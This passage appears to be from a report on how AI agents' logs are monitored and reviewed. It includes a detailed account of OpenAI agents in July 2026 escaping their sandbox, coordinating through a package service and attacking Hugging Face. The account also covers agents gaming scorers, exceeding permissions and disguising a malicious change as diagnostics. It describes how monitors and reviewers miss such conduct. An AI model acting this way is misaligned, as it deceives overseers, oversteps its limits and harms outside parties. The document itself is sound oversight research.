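In the MetaGPT case, the engineer didn't need to remember anything from the architect's session. Agents often start each session with no memory of the last one, but files and databases persist, and their contents can be enough to connect two acts. Some split acts don't need even this connection, as when three duplicate invoices lead to three payments in sessions that could have no contact with one another.

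The agents don't need to coordinate either. The agent that opened the folder had no plan involving the agent that filled it. When agents do coordinate, as about 1,200 OpenAI agents did through a message board in July 2026, their messages may give investigators a useful trail. But copies of the same model may behave alike without communicating. If each of 300 sessions slightly exceeds its permissions in the same way, a reviewer may reasonably excuse any one of them and never learn about the other 299.

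A count across all sessions would reveal that pattern. An OpenAI guide to evaluating multi-agent systems recommends looking for recurring behaviour across all records, since a specialist agent may miss the same signal in many runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that recognising a gradual change also requires a baseline of normal behaviour across sessions, which current agent frameworks don't keep.

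Whether reviewers need to establish intent depends on the purpose of the review. The customer list leaks and somebody has to close the folder whether or not anyone intended the leak. An accidental leak is arguably not misconduct, but motive matters mainly after reviewers have found the act, as it does with a flood of entries. A reviewer who looks only for evidence of a plan will miss every accidental leak, along with any deliberate one whose plan was never written down. US law on cash sensibly separates the two steps. The bank adds up the deposits without asking about motive, and investigators consider purpose afterwards.

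### What companies had found by late 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system reviews an agent's interactions after the session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system had reviewed tens of millions of records in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming. These results are good evidence that blatant misconduct within one conversation was rare, but much weaker evidence about split misconduct, because a monitor can miss it in every conversation it reads.

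The broadest outside assessment is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would almost certainly involve many sessions. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it highly robust.

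METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a later summary of the findings, adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. Agents routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

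These findings make a large hidden conspiracy of agents in early 2026 unlikely. They are less informative about small acts spread over a few sessions. METR's summaries describe individual incidents, rated by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was, and give no figure for misconduct that companies found by linking sessions. The lack of known cases could mean such misconduct is rare or that few people have looked for it. The companies also had some control over what became public. They could redact private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without announcement before approving what METR would disclose about it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

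By October 2026 OpenAI had added more layers to its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews records, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An investigative agent could be well suited to finding split misconduct, because it can start from one odd entry and follow a shared file into the other sessions that used it. But it would need an odd entry to start from, and neither transcript in the folder example has one.

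## How well people and AI models read long records

The worked examples so far used an invented 70% chance that reviewers would recognise misconduct in an entry they had opened. Psychologists have measured how well people spot rare signals in simpler tasks, and researchers have recently begun to measure how well AI reviewers (models assigned to judge conduct) read agents' transcripts.

### Rare signals and tired observers

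During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, and had to press a key whenever it moved two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half-hour. On a two-hour watch they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Volunteers who rested every other half-hour stayed as accurate as they were at the start.

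Later experiments found the same decline with many other signals. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See et al., 1995) pooled 42 of these experiments and found that the size of the decline depended heavily on the task.

Even a fresh observer misses more when there is little to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays:

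| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Volunteers who rarely saw a tool learned to give up early. They often answered "no tool" in less time than they normally needed to find one.

In some of these misses, volunteers gave an answer they didn't intend. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections with more realistic pictures of baggage, volunteers still missed many of the rare targets.

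Experts also miss things they rarely see. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 known cancers to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a batch that was half cancers, they missed 12%.

### From X-rays to transcripts

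None of these experiments used agents' logs. The closest is *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and they were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. So the effect also occurs with text, though an email is much shorter than a transcript.

Log entries are easier to check than Mackworth's double step, which was gone within a second, because they stay in place and a reviewer can take a break, go back or ask a colleague. But misconduct can be harder to look for than the tools in Wolfe's experiment, because volunteers knew they were looking for tools, while misconduct can take a form that nobody has described. A transcript may also take an hour to read, whereas a picture fits into one glance, so reviewers have a strong reason to skim. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis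 in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading only the start and end of some transcripts in order to cover more of them. That is sensible for getting to know a set of records, but it would miss a harmful act in the middle.

The same effects probably occur in log review, though the percentages probably differ. A reviewer who has just dismissed several hundred harmless transcripts is likely to read the next one faster and to want stronger evidence before objecting.

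This effect depends on how rare misconduct is in the reviewer's own queue, not in the whole log. A screen that raises the share of bad entries from 20 in a million to one in fifty therefore reduces the amount of reading and should also make the reviewer more alert to the bad entries that remain. The gain in alertness shrinks if the screen's false alarms accumulate.

### People overseeing AI agents

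There is less evidence about people who oversee agents at work. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode* (Hughes, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful user could approve 99.9%. To find out whether users read requests before approving them, researchers would have to plant harmful ones and count the refusals.

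*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a more direct test. In that trial, published by Anthropic as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, researchers secretly assigned each person's AI agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who starts reviewing a session with the agent's closing summary, since the summary is also an agent's account of what a person should conclude.

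Pistillo and colleagues also quote a developer's admission, in its safety documentation, that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". People who do this have the right record open but fail to recognize what it shows.

No person could read the largest records in full, however attentive they were. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, took about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need between 3,500 and 4,500 years of full-time work to read them all.

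### How an AI monitor chooses what people read

Companies therefore have a model read first. The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. After a session, the company passes the transcript to a monitor, a model with instructions to look for misconduct.
2. The monitor flags the transcripts it finds suspicious.
3. Automated filters discard some of the flags, and other models may summarise the rest.
4. People judge what is left and decide what to do about it.

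This is offline monitoring, which happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first harmful act but may prevent the next.

OpenAI's figures from March 2026, described in the previous section, are the best known. The moderate-severity alerts came to about seven a day, and IT Brief UK reports that they went to two of the company's safety and security teams. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI said it did not cover a small share of traffic, under 0.1%, mostly from custom or local set-ups.

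Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50. These figures come from Pistillo and colleagues, who drew on the company's own reports from the second half of 2026.

| | OpenAI, five months to March 2026 | Anthropic, one week in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts a model read | Tens of millions | 50 to 100 million (estimate) |
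| Flags | About 1,000 of moderate severity | About 100,000 of all kinds |
| Share of transcripts that reached a person | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

Having people read only a tiny share of sessions isn't a fault in itself, because if nearly all sessions are harmless, a good monitor would send people very few. It is harder to judge how much misconduct goes unseen among the 99,950 flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff don't read each week. If the filters picked 50 flags at random, a flagged case of real misconduct would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filters certainly do better than that, but the published figures don't show how much better.

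People can also be slow to act after they start reading. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. Two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the agent. Pistillo and colleagues also consider what happens when many flags arrive at once. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. This illustrates the bottleneck but isn't a forecast, because in an emergency the company would presumably assign more people, and reviewers could judge related flags together.

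### How many test cases reach a person?

Companies test monitors with synthetic transcripts, which contain the kind of harm that a misbehaving agent might do, and count how many the monitor flags. This measures only the second of the four steps. The chance that the whole arrangement works is again a product:

P(caught) = P(monitored) × P(flagged) × P(survives the filters) × P(a person recognises it)

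Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring covers 99% of sessions, the monitor flags 95% of harmful ones, the filters keep 40% of those and people recognise 80% of what they read:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

A company could truthfully publish the 95% while catching 30% of the misconduct.

The main complaint in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic transcripts but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person. Without the missing numbers, an outsider can't calculate the overall chance that a transcript is flagged and reaches a person. GovAI wants companies to publish them.

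OpenAI offered a different kind of evidence, that its monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported on their own. GovAI points out that a perfect score means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Employees report what they notice, so the innocuous-looking entries that a monitor would be most useful for finding are the least likely to be reported. A random sample would be better evidence. If the monitor had caught all of 30 cases drawn at random from all the misconduct that occurred, its true catch rate would very likely be above 90%, because a monitor with a 90% catch rate would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time.

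The last factor, recognition by a person, has had the least attention. Apollo Research has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures of varying severity in real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't evaluate its summarising and human review steps extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Wolfe and Evans's findings suggest that these reviewers may well miss some failures.

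### What AI reviewers find in transcripts

Most published tests of AI reviewers come from people who run benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. The transcript of a benchmark run can show whether the agent earned its score.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They then had a language model search some of the transcripts for shortcuts, broken instructions and other listed behaviours. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts, about 7.5% of the total. In eight cases an agent had found the answer online instead of working it out. On an airline customer-service benchmark, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The search also revealed that this benchmark's makers had mistakenly put real test questions into the instructions of their own example agent,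 so Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of those runs.

The scores had not shown any of this. As Kapoor and colleagues note, a web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's card details while trying. They checked the model's work by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This shows how many flags were right but not how many cases the model missed, because those would be among the transcripts it hadn't flagged.

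In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts to check whether agents' pass rates were sound. It found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*). Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model couldn't do those tasks.

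A simple text search would probably have missed some of these refusals. Dubois and colleagues found a few refusals by searching a set of transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but reading by hand turned up others that contained none of the obvious words. Different generations of models also worded their refusals differently. A language model can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it, which gives it a great advantage over the exact searches described earlier.

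### How accurate are they?

Mohl and colleagues give the most complete measurements. They wrote instructions for finding four kinds of flaw in benchmarks, gave them to both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the results with human graders' judgments. They oversampled flagged transcripts for grading and adjusted the figures to account for this.

| Flaw | AI reviewer | Flawed transcripts caught | Sound transcripts wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
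|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| Answer format unclear | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 37% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 31% |
| Task open to guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 62% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 69% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 16% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 12% |

The same model caught 93% of one kind of flaw and 25% of another, so a single accuracy figure for "an AI reviewer" means very little. Some of the catch rates are rough because there were few confirmed examples of those flaws. The 74% rate for broken tools, for instance, could plausibly be anything above 42%.

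These numbers shouldn't be taken as an upper limit, because both models were mid-tier, newer models have since overtaken them, and Mohl and colleagues made only a limited effort to tune them. Flaws in a benchmark also differ from misconduct by an agent, although an agent that copies a visible answer comes close to misconduct.

The human grades were an imperfect standard too. Graders often disagreed about whether a case counted as a flaw. One was unsure whether it was fair for an agent to use a secret key that it had apparently remembered from its training. The graders could also see the AI reviewers' verdicts while grading the test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Some flaws were hard or impossible for them to find without the AI reviewer's help. If the graders and the AI reviewer both missed a flaw, the transcript would count as sound, so the true catch rates may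 be lower than those in the table.

Missing context caused many of the false alarms. One benchmark requires agents to install the software they need, and GPT-5.4 kept reporting the missing software as a broken tool. On another, where agents chat with a simulated customer, it mistook the customer's messages for leaked information. Sonnet 4.6 avoided both mistakes. On a security benchmark where the agents' task is to look for things they aren't supposed to see, the AI reviewers flagged nearly every transcript because the agent had done so. A company's reviewer that hasn't been told which agents have permission to delete backups would make the same kind of mistake, flagging either every deletion or none.

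### Finding the faulty step

Even when an AI reviewer correctly flags a long transcript, a person still has a lot to read unless the reviewer also points to the right entry. Mohl and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.4 did this for an agent that had to repair a bug in Django, a widely used software framework. GPT-5.4 pointed to message 69, in which the agent opened the official repair in the project's history, and to message 86, in which the agent applied the same change, including the explanatory comment. A person can check those two messages in about a minute.

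Models did poorly on older tests of this skill. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones are much better at long tasks of all kinds, so 14.2% is a poor guide to what is possible in late 2026. The same goes for the finding in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) that models often overlooked facts halfway through a long text.

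The gap between the two figures may persist even if the figures change. A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it, as in the MetaGPT case, where an engineer agent faithfully followed a corrupted specification. To find the cause, a reader has to work backwards through whatever the later steps relied on. Explicit links between steps helped with this in the experiment on multi-agent incidents described earlier, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how the record is structured.

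### Do AI reviewers solve the volume problem?

A person who reads 2,000 of ten million log entries will almost certainly miss a rare one, but a model can read all ten million.

This is a large improvement, and an imperfect reader is enough to get most of it. If a share v of transcripts contains misconduct and a reader catches a share s of what it reads, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

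(1 − v × s)^n

Mohl and colleagues used such calculations to plan their study. To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, they needed about 75 transcripts with a reader who catches 80% of violations, or about 120 with one who catches half. To rule out a rate of 20 per million, the reader who catches half would need to read about 300,000 transcripts, which is infeasible for people but routine for a model.

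Full coverage also lets a company search old records for something new. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described Anthropic's search for cases in which models taking security tests had reached the open internet, after a configuration error left them connected to it. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic used its own models for the closer review, along with tools that examine a model's internal activity. A model that reads every record can still miss problems it has not been asked to look for. One of the four incidents occurred in January but was not discovered until August.

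Monitoring that is said to cover everything also tends to have exceptions. OpenAI's uncovered 0.1% could amount to 20,000 sessions in 20 million, and they aren't a random sample, because they come from unusual set-ups, where unusual behaviour might be expected. Anthropic's estimate covered only its most-used platform, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. Those were conversations with people, not work by agents, but the same thing could happen to any monitor,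 and an empty list of flags doesn't show whether the monitor was running.

Even for the sessions that a model does read, false alarms are a problem, as they are in any screen for rare events. In the example above, a model that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 transcripts, alongside about three real cases. Somebody would still have to review the flagged transcripts to tell them apart.

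A company can give the sorting to a second model, but that model may miss the same things as the first. Measurements by Mohl and colleagues allow a rough check. For transcripts in which the agent could see the answer, GPT-5.4 missed 30% and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58%. Together they caught 75%, compared with the roughly 83% expected if their misses were unrelated. For unclear answer formats, the pair caught 61%, slightly more than the 59% that unrelated misses would give. The margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence that two models from rival companies miss the same things. There is more reason to expect shared mistakes when a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches. If the agent failed to recognise that a file was confidential, the monitor may fail to recognise it too.

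Counting a flag from either model raised the catch rate for visible answers from 70% with GPT-5.4 alone to 75%, but it also raised the share of sound transcripts wrongly flagged from 16% to 20%.

If models condense 100,000 flags into a few pages, a person can read the result, but it is one step further from the event than the agent's own account. A summary can leave out the one entry that mattered, or describe it accurately but make it sound routine, as AI analysts did at points in METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. The reader can guard against this by checking a sample of summaries against the transcripts, including some that the models judged harmless. This takes far less time than reading everything.

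AI reviewers may also be losing some of their best evidence, which is the agent's visible reasoning. It sometimes reveals what the agent's actions leave unclear, such as why it deleted a file. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down and have become better at controlling what the written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace this evidence yet. Without it, a reviewer can still see from the tool calls and their results what the agent did to the 41 backup files, but not whether it knew about the court order.

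## The OpenAI agents' records of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and some reached the internet through it. Many had tasks that no model had solved, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

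The agents left millions of log entries, most of which survived. People at OpenAI had also seen parts of the activity weeks before the attack.

### Signals from May to July

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The table matches the main dates to the steps from recording an act to responding to it.

| Date | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Action, and perhaps recognition |
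| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Recognition of how serious it was, and so action |
| 5 July | An alert led responders to a takeover of the package service, which they shut down and repaired | Recognition: leaders didn't know about the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | Action, based on the same misunderstanding |
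| 8 to 13 July | Transcripts and messages recorded the attack as it happened | Selection |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to stop the runs | None, though stopping took over five hours |

Recording did not fail at any of these points.

The earliest message OpenAI has identified dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. The internal team first noticed the agents' activity about two weeks later, but the technical report doesn't say how the team interpreted the activity or whom they told. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the company did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied.

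On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The responders correctly determined that agents in a security test were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that the test required agents to break into software, so an agent probing a network looked much like an agent doing its job. Similarly, familiar recording errors at Société Générale made the trader's anomalies look ordinary.

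The third signal came late on 4 July, when the agents' own traffic crashed the package service. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used, and OpenAI then started a rebuilt version. This would have been a good response to an ordinary software flaw, but the leaders in charge of it didn't know that agents had been sharing methods with one another, so they repaired the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had internet access again just after midnight on 8 July and a new message board later that day.

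Knowledge of the agents' behavior was split among OpenAI's staff, much as misconduct can be split across sessions. The team in May had seen the message board, the responders in June had seen agents using it to move through the network, and the responders in July had seen the administrator access. Together these facts pointed to a group of agents working to escape their limits. Nobody who approved the restart appears to have known all three.

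From 8 July the problem was which records OpenAI chose to monitor. It already had a model reading tens of millions of its internal coding agents' records, but it had concentrated this monitoring on coding work rather than research runs like these tests. The monitor never received the transcripts, just as Fina's sample never included test certificates.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already held transcripts of the intrusion, but the announcement didn't prompt it to search them because it had no idea they were relevant.

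The alert that finally worked came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Comparing two separately kept records revealed the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

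All of this is OpenAI's own account of its staff's decisions, and no outsider has published a check of it.

### What it took to read the record

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

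| Material or effort | Amount |
|---|---|
| Items in the part of the package service that held the main message board | About 20 million |
| Items in the agents' message format | About 1.2 million |
| Distinct messages and files these made up | Over 70,000 |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 |
| Time at OpenAI's offices | Six days |
| Value of the model use | About $400,000 |
| Analysis written by AI agents | Over a thousand pages |

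Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading at the speed assumed in Pistillo and colleagues' estimate would need 35 to 45 years to read them all. Model use cost about $300 per transcript, although part of that was spent on the messages. That cost is reasonable for investigating a serious incident but probably too high for routine review, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests.

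Finding the right transcripts was difficult even though everyone knew what had happened. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To see how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

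OpenAI then ran a simpler search, for any transcript from those dates that contained the message board's location and the two letters with which agents began their messages. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages:

- For 93, they found the exact action that had written the message.
- For six more, they identified the agent but not the action. In some of these cases the transcript broke off too early or a restart had erased part of it.
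- For one, they found nothing.

They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. This is reasonable, because if the true share had been only 95%, a sample of 100 would have had this few failures about 4% of the time. A company could use this check, a form of reconciliation, whenever its agents leave traces in a second system.

The first search failed because the investigators looked for what they expected an attacker's transcript to contain. In the second, they looked for something every participant had to do to take part, but nobody could have written that search before learning where the message board was.

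The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times for each session, so nobody could tell directly which agent had done something first. OpenAI said that recovering the missing times was not feasible within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from places where an agent had happened to see the time, for instance in a web server's reply. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Errors were larger where clock readings were few. In this report's terms, the missing times were a fault of reviewability, and storing a time with each action would have avoided it.

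### The AI analysts' mistakes

The investigators could read only selected passages. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, often with further agents working under them. Models searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. Other agents then wrote up the findings and picked out passages for people to check.

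These AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the analysis was so long that the investigators had no time to read and use much of it.

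In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it in a note as "isolated diagnostics". The AI analyst that read the transcript and wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

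In this case the review had already selected the right entry and described the event, but it failed to recognize how serious the event was. A reader with only the two analyses might well have thought it minor. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst understated the deception on purpose. They had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is particularly harmful in a reviewer, because an agent that has talked itself into doing something wrong usually leaves its reasons in the transcript.

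GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, also had a conflict of interest, if a model can have one, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model for the analysis would have reduced this risk, but it would have given a competitor's system access to OpenAI's unreleased work.

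Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI help. Both judgements are probably right. Several of the investigation's conclusions are an AI analyst's findings that something did not happen. Such findings are harder to trust than a finding that something did happen, which is easy to check if the analyst points to the passage.

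### Volume, wording and splitting in this case

The volume of this material created what Stohl and colleagues call inadvertent opacity, because the agents did not produce it to hide anything. About 87% of the 1.2 million message entries were pieces of some 5,900 files, which agents had to split up because each entry could hold only a short text. The volume also hindered the agents themselves. One set up its own mailbox after noting that the main list of messages had reached 14 megabytes.

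In fact, volume helped to expose the agents, since it was their traffic that crashed the package service on 4 July.

The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also sampled the roughly 18.8 million other items in the same store as the messages. They estimated that over 90% had to do with cheating on security tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the service. By late July, anyone who had opened ten items at random would almost certainly have seen something strange, so a low chance of finding a suspicious item does not explain why nobody noticed the messages. The store existed to supply software, and apparently nobody thought of it as a record of agents' conduct.

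Most of the misconduct wasn't disguised either. The agents wrote their messages in a dense shorthand, but their visible reasoning was often blunt. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators found that agents often thought about getting past the scorer and automatic security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. The note about diagnostics was one of the few clear exceptions they found.

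The attack was split across sessions. One agent found working credentials, another reproduced and shared a method, and hundreds more built on the results. A reviewer would have had to link sessions to learn how large the operation was or which agents were directing it. But one transcript would often have been enough to raise the alarm, because so many contained plain misconduct. OpenAI later ran the reviewing model from its coding product on some of the transcripts. In preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

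The events of 19 July are a better example of a connection that a reviewer could not see in any single transcript. Agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found secret key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. They needed no contact with the earlier agents. A reviewer would have to trace the key material from one run to the next to see how the second group got in.

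The records were fairly complete and accurate. Restarts erased about 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they joined the message board, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified some tool results in small tests. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no case where one succeeded.

They couldn't rule out changes to the messages from the attack, because agents had gained administrator access by the time OpenAI copied the message store on 20 July. A digest of the store from 13 July, held outside the agents' reach, would have shown whether those messages changed afterwards.

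### OpenAI's review of older records

After the incident, OpenAI ran its newest monitors over the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. In that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, so a reviewer who tracked only that rate would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data.

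Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

OpenAI could trace the habit to its probable origin because it had kept the records. If someone had searched them for this behaviour in May or June, OpenAI could have corrected the training before producing the model that attacked Hugging Face.

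The results are weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect new kinds of behaviour, because OpenAI improved them specifically to catch the kinds seen in the incident. The technical report also gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

### Alerts and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to the kind of run in which the incident happened. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring now covers all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the Astra model. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Suspicious cases go to an automated investigator that can page staff. The chance that such a transcript is monitored has therefore risen from almost zero to near certainty.

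OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly for days. But OpenAI made the claim after adjusting its monitors with the incident in mind, and it hasn't said how many false pages the same settings would have produced. More importantly, an earlier warning would not have been enough by itself, because the alert of 27 June reached staff two weeks before the breach and they let the run continue.

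A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams who are paged to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

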